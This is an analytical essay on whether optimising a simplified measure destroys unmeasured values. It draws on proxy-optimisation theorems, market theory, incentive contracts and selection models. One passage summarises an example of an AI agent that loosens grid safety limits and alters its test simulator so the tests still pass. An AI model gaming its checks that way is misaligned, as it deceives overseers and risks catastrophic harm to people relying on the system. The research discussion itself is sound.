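A measure can also include a value but give it too little weight. Suppose a household spends its budget on two goods that matter equally, and the value of a budget is the average of the natural logarithms of the two amounts. An agent shops for the household using a proxy that gives the two logarithms the wrong weights. The proxy is highest when the last euro spent on each good raises it equally, which happens when each good's share of the budget equals its weight. The best split is even, so any error in the weights reduces the value the household gets.

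| Weights in the proxy | Loss of value | Equally harmful cut to a well-spent budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.51 | 40% |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.61 | 80% |
| 1 and 0 | no limit | 100% |

For any number of goods with true weights *w* and proxy weights *v*, each set adding up to 1, the loss is the sum over all goods of

*w* × ln(*w* / *v*).

Information theorists call this quantity the Kullback-Leibler divergence. They use it to measure how poorly one set of probabilities approximates another, such as how much longer messages become when someone designs a code for the wrong letter frequencies. It is zero when the two sets agree and grows slowly for small errors. It becomes infinite when *v* is zero for something whose true weight is not zero, just as a code with no symbol for a letter cannot transmit that letter.

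In this example, underweighting a good does much less harm than omitting it. But the logarithm makes every good essential, however minor. If a good has a true weight of 1%, a proxy that gives it a hundredth of that weight harms the household about as much as a 4% cut in its budget, while a proxy that omits it does as much harm as losing the whole budget. Few people would accept that losing a minor pleasure is that bad.

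Whether a small weight is safe also depends on the form of the proxy. The agent above had a proxy with diminishing returns, so it always bought some of each good. Suppose instead that the proxy adds up the units of the two goods with weights of 0.51 and 0.49, and that both goods cost the same. The agent then spends the whole budget on the first good, and the household loses everything, even though the proxy counts both goods and weights them almost correctly. This supports Neth's objection that a proxy can simplify without omitting anything. One of his examples is a planner who doesn't know how much two features matter and so adds them up.

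Neth also considers proxies that correlate with what people value but include none of it. For example, someone who cares about health might count steps. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem still applies, because its proof requires only that the proxy increase with the things it counts. If health and steps compete for the same resources, the optimiser drives health to its minimum, however strongly the two correlated beforehand.

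### Neth's conditions for harm

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the household with logarithmic values ranks its options the same way as a household with multiplied values. "Nothing is left" and "the loss has no limit" describe the same outcome on two scales. Neth makes a similar objection to the compactness condition in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem, which fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. One can compress a utility function that meets the condition so that its values stay between 0 and 1, without changing any comparison between states. The condition then fails, although the optimiser behaves as before and people dislike the result just as much.

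He also finds the condition too weak, because the theorem guarantees harm only when floors are low enough. In his example, two features *x* and *y* cannot fall below zero, 2^*x* + 2^*y* cannot exceed 20, and utility is *x* + *y*. Maximising *x* alone gives a utility of about 4.25, which is an improvement if *x* and *y* both start at 2 but a loss if they both start at 3. The compactness condition holds in both cases.

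Neth proposes two conditions in its place:

- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state with the highest utility, at least one feature that the proxy omits is above its floor.
- Actual Balance: at least one omitted feature is above its floor today, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its floor is worse than today.

Minimal Balance implies that maximising the proxy misses the best outcome. Actual Balance implies that maximising it eventually makes the world worse than it was at the start. Neither condition depends on the scale of utility. Minimal Balance requires only that some states be best, and Actual Balance requires only that states can be ranked from worse to better.

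Two measures of loss go with these conditions: ideal proxy loss, which compares the result with the best feasible state, and actual proxy loss, which compares it with the starting point. In the example that starts at 2 and 2, the ideal loss is about 2.4 and the actual loss is about −0.25, so the optimiser improves the world but misses most of the possible improvement. According to Neth, working out one's true values and maximising those is worthwhile if the effort takes away no more value than the ideal loss.

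Actual Balance is the more useful condition for judging competition, but it assumes a lot. In the four-attribute example, if value is a product, the condition holds from any start with all attributes above zero. If value is a sum, it holds only when the world's value is already above 17.3 out of a possible 20, because an optimiser that counts three attributes can reach 17.3 without the fourth. So the condition partly restates the disagreement about how values combine. Neth supports it by suggesting that the present world is somewhat balanced for a reason, and he gives the example of an academic department that maximises its number of publications. Once the significance of each paper has fallen to its minimum, no number of papers makes up for it. The argument is convincing for research, but it is less clear whether 35 cents off each loaf makes up for seven hours of a baker's day.

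Where Actual Balance holds, unlimited competition on the measure leads to a state worse than the present. This goes further than the narrow claim, which leaves open whether the final state is bad. It is also much weaker and much easier to believe than the claim that nothing of value survives.

### Errors in a nearly perfect measure

Price omits almost everything, so we can learn little from it about how accurate a measure must be for unlimited optimisation to be safe. Cross and colleagues investigate this question. They call a proxy measure catastrophic if every optimiser that pursues it, from every starting point, lowers true value to the worst feasible level as the optimiser's power grows.

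Suppose a world has finitely many states, each rated from 0 to 1, and a test limits how often the proxy may disagree with true value. If no state is perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass any test that permits even one disagreement, because it can rate the worst state 1. If some states are perfect, a catastrophic proxy has to misjudge all of them as well as the worst state, so value is less fragile when more states are perfect. This second result assumes that true value takes at least three different levels. For example, if a tenth of all states are perfect, a proxy that is wrong about fewer than a tenth of all states cannot be catastrophic, although it may still do partial harm.

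A continuous world lacks this protection. Cross and colleagues prove that for any tolerance and any permitted rate of disagreement above zero, some catastrophic proxy passes. This proxy is the narrow spike of false value described earlier. For proxies that count everything people value, such as the restaurant manager's, the harm depends on the shape of the feasible set. Some feasible sets rule out even partial harm, but Cross and colleagues consider them just as unnatural as those that permit total catastrophe.

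None of these theorems shows that harmful proxies are likely. That would require knowing how probable each proxy is. Cross and colleagues suggest that simpler proxies may be more probable, since machine learning seems to favour simple functions. But a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and by choosing the language one can make any given proxy as probable or improbable as one likes.

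### Why moderate pressure does less harm

The loss depends on how strongly the measure is optimised as well as on how accurate it is. In the railway example, Cross and colleagues give the four settings of the junction true values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. The proxy values are the same except that the crash gets 1. One of their model optimisers multiplies the probability of each setting by exp(*k* × proxy value), where *k* is the optimiser's power, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If all four settings start out equally likely, the average true value barely falls from 0.50 at *k* = 0 to 0.49 at *k* = 1, but it drops to 0.26 at *k* = 10 and below 0.01 at *k* = 50.

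For this reason Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as quantilizers, which choose at random from a top fraction of the options instead of always taking the top-ranked one. For example, a junction with twenty two-way switches has about a million settings. If the proxy wrongly ranks a single fatal setting highest, a maximiser chooses it every time, while a quantilizer that picks from the top tenth chooses it about once in 100,000 attempts.

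Goldilocks' law, the theorem by Marklund and colleagues that some proxy does good under some level of pressure, has a similar explanation. In their model, the agent is penalised for moving away from the best behaviour available without any information. Slight pressure raises true value if the proxy and true value tend to rise together across the behaviours the agent would otherwise have chosen among. The proxy can be badly wrong about extreme outcomes and still help, because a weakly optimising agent rarely reaches them. The proxy for the four-setting junction fails this test because the crash is a quarter of all the possibilities, so even slight pressure lowers true value a little.

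Neth suggests optimising until things start to get worse, then stopping. This rule requires less knowledge than designing a good proxy. Somebody has to be able to tell whether life is improving overall, but not by how much or in which respect. He concedes that even this is difficult. Harm can arrive late, and other events can hide it or cause a decline unrelated to the optimisation.

### Whether a short description must omit something important

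Marklund and colleagues offer the most direct support for the idea that short targets are dangerous. In their electricity grid example, an agent must minimise the number of outages and pass regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which sensors trigger when their readings cross a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, which leaves the grid liable to a catastrophic blackout. A designer who foresaw this could forbid it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance, so they expect a safe target to need a very long description.

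Their lower bound on that length was *D* / *a*. Here *D* is another Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the safety threshold with the result of pursuing an arbitrary goal, and *a* is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. The bound of 2.3 million bits came from an attainability of one in a million. With an attainability of one half, the same formula gives less than 5 bits, less than a single typed character. Nearly all of the length therefore comes from the assumption that any particular outcome is probably unattainable.

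This assumption matters most when similar outcomes share the same value. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping outcomes into clusters hardly lowers the bound, but they suppose that the outcomes in a cluster are either all attainable or all unattainable. If a cluster instead contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent can reach the cluster about 63% of the time, and the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to less than 4. Reality presumably lies between the two cases. A short target could be safe if the bound is low, but a low bound doesn't prove that it is.

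The bound can't support Fragility either, because its assumptions already include something like Fragility. Marklund and colleagues have in mind a world where most outcomes are worth almost nothing, so a powerful agent with an arbitrary goal nearly always produces one of them. They contrast an untrained robot, which falls over and does no harm, with a superintelligent robot that rearranges the world to suit a random goal. If a large share of outcomes were fairly good, *D* would be small and so would the bound.

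They also assume that the designer fixes the target before the agent learns about its environment. A short instruction telling the agent to find out what people want can avoid this restriction. Marklund and colleagues name three ways the agent could do this: the designer can correct it as it acts, it can ask questions, and it can learn about the designer's wishes from the environment. The full description of what people want would still be long, but nobody would have to write it down first. Whether customers' purchases give a market this kind of information is a question for economic theory.

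A short description therefore doesn't have to omit anything important. A hedonist thinks "as much pleasure as possible" is a complete description of what is valuable. Most people disagree because they think other things are worth having too, not because the phrase is short. Length also depends on the language, as does the simplicity of a proxy. "Price" is short because English has a word for it. A thousand-page specification could still leave out something important, such as boredom.

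Checking for omissions in the measures people actually compete on requires no theory of description length. For example, the price of a loaf contains no term for the baker's free time. Inspection like this is enough to support the premise Omission for the axes "we know about". Extending the premise to every short axis that anyone could devise would require a proof, which the theorem by Marklund and colleagues does not provide for values as patterned as ours.

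## What the theory of markets says

In economic theory, perfect competition removes economic profit, which is narrower than profit in the everyday sense and much narrower than value. Buyers still gain, some sellers may gain too, and how well sellers live depends on what else they could be doing.

### Who gains when the price falls to cost

On the street of bakeries, undercutting and new shops pushed the price down to marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. If a good sells for €3 and its marginal cost is €2, any seller can gain by making another unit and offering it at €2.90. Undercutting is profitable until the price reaches €2. If the price drops below that, sellers produce less or leave the market until it recovers.

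Four measures of gain are easy to confuse:

- Accounting profit: what a seller takes in minus what it pays out.
- Economic profit: accounting profit minus what the owner's time and money would have earned in their best alternative use.
- Producer surplus: what sellers receive above the least they would have accepted.
- Consumer surplus: what buyers would have been willing to pay above what they do pay.

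On the street of bakeries, each baker had to cover €60 a day. If €25 of this is for rent and fuel and €35 is for the baker's living expenses, a baker who breaks even has an accounting profit of €35 a day. The economic profit is zero if another job would pay €35 a day for the same work.

If a nearby mill pays €35 for an eight-hour day, nobody will bake for fifteen hours for the same money. Bakers leave until the price of bread is back at about €1.75, the price at which bakers have eight free hours. Some may choose to work longer for more money and sell a little cheaper, but competition can't leave them worse off than they would be at the mill. Free time therefore stays well above the one hour that the body needs, even though every textbook condition holds, so the narrow claim is false on this street. How much this protects bakers depends on the mill's pay and hours.

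It also depends on free exit. Mowshowitz uses the term "super-perfect competition" for markets that sellers can't easily leave, such as ride-hailing apps and, at times, airlines. Too many firms enter these markets in the hope of later profits, and the price can then stay below cost.

A simple example shows how buyers and sellers share the gains. Suppose demand is *P* = 10 − *Q*, so the first unit is worth about €10 to a buyer and each further unit is worth a little less. If every unit costs €2 to make, competition brings the price down to €2, and buyers take 8 units. Their total gain is the area of a right triangle with two sides of 8, or €32. Sellers only cover their costs.

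Now let marginal cost be 2 + *Q*, because each further unit comes from a worse oven. The market settles where 10 − *Q* = 2 + *Q*, at 4 units and a price of €6. Buyers gain €8 in total, and so do sellers.

| Market | Price | Units | Buyers' gain | Sellers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, constant cost of 2 | 2 | 8 | 32 | 0 |
| Monopoly, constant cost of 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Competition, marginal cost of 2 + *Q* | 6 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

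With a constant cost, replacing the monopolist with competitors raises the total gain from 24 to 32. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post made the same point with the example of a single apple grower in a world of orange growers. That grower can charge monopoly prices, but once anyone can plant apples, people get more apples at lower prices.

Mowshowitz wrote that perfect competition destroys all producer surplus and leaves producers without slack. Another commenter called this completely wrong. Mowshowitz's claim holds when costs are constant, as in the first row, but not when they rise. A baker with a good oven who makes a loaf for €3 and sells it for €6 can use the difference to work shorter hours and still stay in business. If a landlord owns the oven, the rent will rise until the landlord has the slack instead.

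### When the axis is whatever buyers want

Economists call an outcome Pareto efficient if no feasible change would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. According to the first welfare theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. The theorem needs these assumptions:

- Everyone takes prices as given.
- Everything that anyone cares about has a market and a price, so people affect each other only through prices.
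- Buyers know what they are buying.
- Whatever people have, some small change in it would make them better off.

To prove this, suppose some other feasible outcome is better for one baker and worse for nobody. At current prices, the baker's new bundle of goods and rest must cost more than the baker can afford, or the baker would already have chosen it. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least what they spend now, or they could have bought something better for the same money. Together, the new bundles therefore cost more than everyone's combined income. But that income equals the value of everything people own and firms produce, and profit-maximising firms have already made that value as large as they can at these prices. So the other outcome isn't feasible.

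This is consistent with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem that omitted attributes fall to their floors, because the welfare theorem assumes that nothing is omitted. If buyers can see into kitchens and will pay 10 cents more for a loaf from a clean one, then clean-kitchen bread is a separate good with its own price. A baker who saves 5 cents by not scrubbing gets 10 cents less for the loaf. The axis of competition is then value for money as buyers judge it, which is as complex as what buyers want. Nobody has to write those wants down, because purchases reveal them one at a time. The premise Omission therefore fails in such a market for everything buyers can see and will pay for.

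Paying for an attribute doesn't guarantee a good supply of it. The distinction in *Moloch* between winning on one strength and needing a minimum of several also applies to buyers. Suppose a baker has ten units of effort to divide between taste and purity. If buyers add the two and count taste double, the winning loaf is all taste, even though purity counts for something. If they judge a loaf by the weaker of the two, the winner has five units of each. If they use the same sum as before but refuse any loaf with less than three units of purity, the winner has exactly three. *Moloch* also suggests that elections may help more by ruling out terrible options that could never win than through the final vote. One reader commented that if the most successful mix for a party is 80% fluff and 20% substance, competition will push parties towards that mix. Voters would still get some substance, but only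 as much as helps a party win.

Efficiency is also a weak standard. An outcome in which one person owns everything is Pareto efficient if that person would lose by sharing. A street where bakers with nowhere else to go have one free hour a day is also Pareto efficient if giving them more rest would make bread more expensive for someone else. The welfare theorem can't refute the broad claim, because an efficient world may still be terrible.

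### What buyers' choices leave out

The welfare theorem fails when a sale harms people who take no part in it. Suppose that, in the market where demand is 10 − *Q* and baking costs €2, smoke from the ovens costs the neighbours €4 for every loaf. Competition still brings the price to €2 and sales to 8 loaves. Buyers gain €32 and the neighbours lose €32, so the market creates no net value. A tax of €4 a loaf would cut sales to 4 and leave a net gain of €8. If the harm were greater than €4 a loaf, the untaxed market would do more harm than good, even though every sale suits both buyer and seller. This is the closest ordinary economics comes to Mowshowitz's conclusion, and the conclusion follows only when the harm is large enough.

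Buyers also can't pay for quality they don't see. Alexander imagined coffee growers who find a toxic pesticide that increases their yield and that their customers don't know about. *Moloch* answers that harmful food is an easy story for journalists, and that technological progress will bring more information. Readers replied that the American food industry had lobbied successfully for laws against filming how farms treat animals, and that companies can use British libel law against critics. So whether sellers compete on hidden quality depends on how much buyers can find out about it, and sellers have a reason to limit that. The problem is worse in a trade such as surgery, where even the patient can seldom judge the service.

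The market partly protects sellers' own values. A baker's wish for rest affects the market because it determines the wage needed to draw the baker away from the mill. But if buyers can't taste sawdust in bread, a baker who refuses on principle to use it has to pay for that principle out of surplus. Bakers have no surplus with constant costs, while some have plenty with rising costs, though how long they last depends on selection over time.

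The price system gives people a reason to cut a value if no purchase expresses it and it uses time or materials that somebody else will pay for. One commenter argued that consumers' preferences in economic theory are preferences among goods, whereas the values that people call fragile concern the whole of life. That distinction is correct, but it doesn't support the commenter's conclusion that competition can't affect those values.

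Finally, a market responds only to wants that people can pay to satisfy. When bread costs €2, a hungry person with €1 gets none, while a rich person may buy the same loaf to feed a horse. This can happen even when every assumption of the welfare theorem holds. The single measure can therefore be as complex as human wants and still give no weight to some people's wants.

### Paying for what one can measure

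Like the buyer of a loaf, an employer wants some things from a worker that are hard to observe. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when the employer rewards only the part that is easy to measure. Their leading example is the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever the test covered. In 1989 a geography teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

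In the model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into a measured task and an unmeasured one. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance. If the measure is exact, or the worker doesn't mind risk, the best bonus is

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂.

*B*₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and *B*₂ is the value of a little more on the unmeasured task. *C*₂₂ is how quickly the burden of extra effort on the unmeasured task rises as the worker does more of it. *C*₁₂ is how much doing more of one task raises the burden of extra effort on the other. When the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk, the best bonus is closer to zero.

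The sign of *C*₁₂ determines whether the unmeasured task lowers or raises the best bonus. Suppose *B*₁ and *B*₂ are both 1. If the tasks compete for the worker's attention and *C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂ is 0.5, the best bonus falls from 1 to 0.5. If the tasks support each other and the ratio is −0.5, the best bonus rises to 1.5, because rewarding one task also brings more of the other. If the tasks compete with the same ratio of 0.5 but the unmeasured one is worth three times as much, the best bonus is −0.5, so the employer would do best to penalise measured output even though it is useful. Competition for effort therefore plays the same role here as competition for resources did in the theorems about optimisation.

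The strongest result concerns a builder remodeling a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy, helpful advice or attention to detail. The builder cares only about total effort, not how it is divided. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worthless without any unmeasured care, the best contract of this kind pays a fixed sum and no bonus for finishing on time. Even a small bonus would shift all the builder's effort to speed, because only time spent on speed would earn extra. The proof assumes that people like to work up to a certain point, so a builder paid a fixed sum still puts in some effort and is willing to divide it as the owner asks. It also assumes that care is essential, the same assumption that made value collapse when it was modeled as a mathematical product.

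*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies the lesson to the design of rewards for AI systems. A robot sent to get coffee has two tasks, getting the coffee and not harming the people in the break room, but its designer may think of them as one. Improving only the reward for getting coffee can make the robot worse at avoiding harm.

An employer can weaken a bonus because the employer bears the loss when unmeasured work suffers, but nobody on the street of bakeries can weaken the reward for a low price. Companies that compete with one another can still shield their own employees from strong incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fast-food chains, in which franchise holders keep at least 90% of their sales while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. They also cite studies of electronics firms, in which the difficulty of measuring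 an individual's sales was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own sales staff instead of independent agents. Both patterns fit the model, though other explanations are possible. Strong competition between firms may therefore produce weak incentives inside them. Weak incentives protect unmeasured work that the firm profits from, such as keeping customers loyal, but they give the firm no reason to protect anything else.

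Publishing more information can help the market reward hidden quality, but it can also give people more to fake. *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (2020) models a worker whose pay depends on what the market expects of the worker, not on a contract. The worker can put effort into productive work or into window dressing, which only improves appearances. Window dressing is pure waste, but it benefits the worker, so a rating agency that cares about welfare may want to withhold some information.

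### Whether wages fall to subsistence

The job at the mill protected the bakers, but the mill has competitors too. Mowshowitz predicted disaster for a wholly competitive world, where workers are interchangeable and production scales perfectly. He thinks labour can never be in short supply there, so employers pay only what keeps a worker alive. Savings earn nothing because capital is also abundant. Anyone who spends time or money on rest, reserves or children runs down their capital and loses work to people who don't. He calls the result "a Disneyland with no children", where goods may be very cheap but nobody has anything left to buy them with.

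Commenters replied that competition alone doesn't have these effects. Wages fall to subsistence only if workers are extremely abundant. The traditional argument, the iron law of wages, gets this abundance by assuming that people have more children whenever they can afford them. One commenter pointed out that for two centuries richer people have generally had fewer. Likewise, capital earns a positive return as long as it is scarce at all. Zero economic profit is easier to explain, because anyone can start a firm in a perfectly competitive market, so firms are never scarce.

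A small model separates the effects of competition from those of abundance. Suppose *N* workers on a fixed area of land produce 200√*N* loaves a day, and each worker needs two loaves a day to subsist. One more worker adds about 100/√*N* loaves a day, and competition among employers and workers sets the daily wage at that amount.

| Workers | Output | Wage per worker | Total wages | Rent to landowners |
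|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2,500 | 10,000 | 2 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Competition is perfect in both rows, which differ only in the number of workers. The wage is five times subsistence with fewer workers and exactly subsistence with more. Even when the wage is at subsistence, landowners receive half of all output. Another commenter raised this point by asking whether the landowners could at least be the ones who enjoy the wealth.

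Mowshowitz answered that he was working out where a wholly competitive and unchanging world would settle, not describing one competitive market or any period of history. He argued that wages in such a world could stay above subsistence only if the demand for goods exceeded the labour available to make them, and he asked where that demand would come from. He treated land as capital like any other, and argued that buyers would bid up its price until it returned no more than anything else. Landlords would be very rich, but they would be few, and their wealth would last only for a time. When a commenter put the historical return on land at roughly 3 to 5% a year, Mowshowitz replied that his argument was conditional and that the world it assumed had never existed. He also acknowledged that his model was not the standard one and relied on unstated steps that mattered more than he had first realised.

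The commenters have the stronger argument. Everything an economy produces goes to somebody, as wages, rent, a return on capital or profit. If profit and the return on capital are both zero, all output must go to wages and rent. Workers can then be at subsistence only if landowners take the rest, or if the population has grown until nothing is left over. Perfect scaling makes Mowshowitz's case harder to defend. If twice as many workers always make twice as much, and capital costs nothing, firms competing for workers will bid the wage up to everything a worker produces. The workers' spending then provides the demand for those goods. A high price for land doesn't remove the rent either, since a landlord who keeps the land and spends the rent on art will receive the same rent next year.

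Population growth could still make the prediction come true. The commenter who rejected the iron law conceded that if some cultures keep having more children than others, they will eventually make up most of humanity, and wages could then fall to subsistence. This is the same argument as Alexander's island of rats, and it requires competition between ways of life as well as between firms. Mowshowitz suggested that low birth rates might already be a sign of competition so strong that young people can't afford children. But that mechanism would limit itself, because fewer children mean fewer workers and, in the model above, higher wages.

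### Rival suppliers with different faults

Competition can also serve a buyer well when every supplier has the wrong goals. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove such a result for AI systems in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. In their model, a user called Alice has to choose an action, and several AI systems know things that would help her. Each system's provider wants to influence her choice, may not share her goals, and decides in advance how its system will converse.

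The condition is that Alice's utility must be close to some weighted average of the providers' utilities. Write *u* for her utility, *U*₁ to *U*ₖ for theirs, and *w*₁ to *w*ₖ for weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Then for every action and every state of the world,

*w*₁*U*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ + *c*

must be within ε of *u*, where *c* is a constant. In geometric terms, Alice's utility lies near the convex hull of the others, the set of all their weighted averages. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults systems sponsored by drug companies. Each system wants good treatment but also favours its sponsor's drugs. If every relevant company takes part, these biases cancel out in the average.

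In the version that is easiest to interpret, Alice evaluates all the systems and then uses only the one that serves her best. Collina and colleagues prove that in every Nash equilibrium, where no provider can gain by changing its system alone, she does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned system. Suppose she did worse. Any provider could then get her to choose its system by offering what an aligned provider would offer. In equilibrium, no provider gains by doing this, so each must like the equilibrium outcome at least as much as the aligned one. The weighted average of their utilities must therefore be at least as high under the equilibrium outcome. But that average tracks Alice's utility to within ε, so the equilibrium outcome can't be more than 2ε worse for her, which contradicts the assumption.

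The number of rivals matters less than whether their biases differ. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and each of ten drug companies gains an extra 0.3 when the doctor prescribes its own drug. With equal weights, the average bias in favour of any drug over no drug is 0.03, and the theorem limits the doctor's loss to the same amount. If all ten instead gain 0.3 from any prescription, perhaps because they have the same owner, the average bias is 0.3, and the doctor could lose that much however many more such companies enter the market. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a small loss when competing suppliers all neglect the same thing.

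Collina and colleagues tested whether weighted averages of several systems come closer to a person's values than any single system. They had a language model rate 1,000 moral scenarios, treated its ratings as the human's, and produced 100 imperfect copies by rewording the instructions. The best weighted combination of the copies had about 52% less squared error than the best single copy. For film ratings by real people, the reduction was about 75% (71% when the weights had to add up to 1). A simple average did worse on the films than the best single system, so the weights matter. In opinion polls, combinations of nine language models also matched individual respondents better than any one model did.

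These tests only partly support the condition, because they measured average error, whereas the theorem requires a limit on the largest error, and because the "human" in the moral scenarios was a language model. Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria for small games with up to six providers. Alice never did worse than the theorem allows and often did much better. In most cases, adding a second provider helped her considerably.

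An important difference from the street of bakeries is that the model's providers care about what Alice does even if she chooses a rival's system, whereas a baker cares about making the sale. The model also assumes that Alice can work out how well each system serves her, which excludes hidden quality. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that real users may not reason so well, that providers may not reach equilibrium, and that the model has only one user.

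Competition on several measures does not necessarily make competitors alike either. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) model competition among LLM developers, who divide their investment among capabilities such as coding and mathematics to win more comparisons against rivals. Developers who are similarly productive at turning investment into results can end up with similar LLMs. With two capabilities and two developers, each four times as productive as the other at a different capability, there is an equilibrium in which each invests only in its strength. But very different developers can also end up with nearly identical capability profiles, because the same scoring rewards them all.

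Raman and colleagues compared this with ratings from LM Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's preferences between models. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%. Yet in 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer stayed on the same side of its expected score in every quarter, so some relative strengths and weaknesses lasted. The researchers do not claim that the leaderboard caused either pattern. Their theoretical model includes only capabilities that count towards winning, so it predicts variety among those capabilities and makes no prediction about attributes that don't affect the comparisons.

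## What models of selection over time show

On the street of bakeries, some bakers keep their customers and others close, and the street changes as one kind of baker becomes more common than another. Models of selection describe this process. The premise Pressure instead treats competition as a single strong optimiser, although nobody optimises the street as a whole.

### How fast a costly value disappears

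Biologists and economists both use the replicator equation:

d*x*ᵢ / d*t* = *x*ᵢ × (*f*ᵢ − *F*).

Here *x*ᵢ is type *i*'s share of the population, *f*ᵢ is that type's growth rate, and *F* is the population's average growth rate. A type becomes more common when it grows faster than average and rarer when it grows more slowly. The types could be animals with different genes, or bakers who close on Sundays because they value a day of rest and bakers who stay open.

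Selection removes Sunday closing from the street under the same conditions in which it removed art from Alexander's island. Bakers must differ in whether they close on Sundays, new bakers must copy those who do well, and those who close must lose customers as a result, year after year. People must also not keep taking up Sunday rest for reasons unrelated to business.

Suppose all these conditions hold, and a value costs its holders 1 percent of their offspring or imitators in each generation. The ratio of holders to others then shrinks to 0.99 of its previous size every generation. For the holders to fall from 99 percent of the population to 1 percent, the ratio has to go from 99 to 1/99, a fall by a factor of 9,801. The number of generations this takes is

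ln 9,801 / (−ln 0.99) ≈ 914.

| Cost of the value per generation | Generations from 99% to 1% | Long-run share if 0.1% of the others take it up each generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 87 | 1% |
| 1% | 914 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 9,186 | 100% |

With human generations of 25 years, 914 generations take about 23,000 years, and the value has to remain a disadvantage throughout. Imitation can be much faster. If bakers reconsider their habits every month and the same 1 percent disadvantage applies, Sunday closing is nearly gone after 76 years.

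The last column of the table drops the condition about fresh supply. If holders have a share *x* and a selective disadvantage of 1 percent, selection multiplies the share of the others by 1 / (1 − 0.01*x*) in each generation, while conversion turns 0.1 percent of the others into holders. The two effects balance when 0.01*x* = 0.001, so the value settles at 10 percent of the population. In general, the long-run share is the conversion rate divided by the disadvantage, and a value whose disadvantage is smaller than the conversion rate spreads to everyone. If a few young rats on Alexander's island discovered painting for themselves in every generation, the island would always have some art. In such cases the narrow claim is false, because the value stays above its lowest possible level.

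In this model, a value that doesn't affect competitive success, like the baker's humming, keeps its share. In a small population, a value that reduces success can also survive by chance. Suppose half of all competitors hold a value that reduces their success by 1 percent, and nobody adopts or drops it. By a standard approximation from population genetics, everyone ends up holding the value in about 1 in 22,000 cases if there are 1,000 competitors, but in 38 percent of cases if there are only 50.

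If each type's growth rate stays constant, selection resembles optimisation in that it raises the average growth rate *F*, at a speed equal to the variance of growth rates in the population. Animal breeders use a related rule, the breeder's equation, to predict how much a trait will change in one generation. But *F* stops rising when the variation runs out, so selection leaves the fastest-growing of the existing types, which may be far from the best possible.

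The average can also fall, because a type's success often depends on which other types are around. Alexander (2020), in *Studies On Slack*, gives the example of foxes that hunt rabbits. Foxes that breed quickly replace foxes that breed slowly, until there are more foxes than the rabbits can feed and most of them starve. The faster breeders win at each step, but the foxes as a whole don't end up with more surviving young. Competition on a single measure can therefore sacrifice other things without increasing what it measures.

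### Which traders a market keeps

Economists have long used selection to justify treating firms as optimisers. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that firms needn't know how to maximise profit. Those that happen to make a profit survive, and others copy them. Survival in his account requires only positive profits, not the highest possible ones. Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, argued that whatever guides a manager, even habit or chance, the business will lose resources unless its behaviour comes close to maximising returns. If so, economists could assume that firms act as if they maximised returns.

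*Evolution and Market Behavior* (Blume and Easley, 1992) examines when a market selects the better decision-maker, using a model in which traders repeatedly divide their wealth among risky assets. If all traders save the same fraction, the market favours the one whose investment rule gives the highest average growth in the logarithm of wealth. A trader with accurate beliefs but the wrong attitude to risk can therefore lose everything to one with mistaken beliefs, if the mistakes bring the second trader's bets closer to the rule that maximises this growth.

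Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save. He also assumed complete markets, in which people can trade on every possible event. Among equally patient traders, those who predict accurately then end up with all the wealth, whatever their attitudes to risk. In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) extended the result to traders who differ in patience. When events are independent from year to year, one can give each trader a survival index,

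ln β − *D*,

where β is how much the trader values consumption next year relative to this year, and *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the trader's beliefs from the true probabilities. Any trader whose index is below the highest ends up with a vanishing share.

Suppose a fair coin determines which of two assets pays. Anna knows the coin is fair and has a β of 0.95, so her index is −0.051. Ben thinks heads has a 60 percent chance, which makes his *D* about 0.020. If his β is 0.96, his index is −0.061 and Anna takes over the market. If his β is 0.98, his index is −0.041 and he takes over, despite being wrong about the coin.

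A trader's attitude to risk affects how quickly a losing trader's consumption shrinks, but not whether it does. Traders in a complete market trade until the last euro of consumption is worth the same to each of them, after weighting by patience and by how likely they think each event is. The weights multiply year after year, so the value of an extra euro to the loser grows without limit compared with its value to the winner. Total consumption stays within fixed bounds in the model, so this can happen only if the loser's consumption shrinks towards zero, whatever the trader's attitude to risk. Blume and Easley also showed that the result can fail in incomplete markets, where a trader with false beliefs may save more and displace one with true beliefs.

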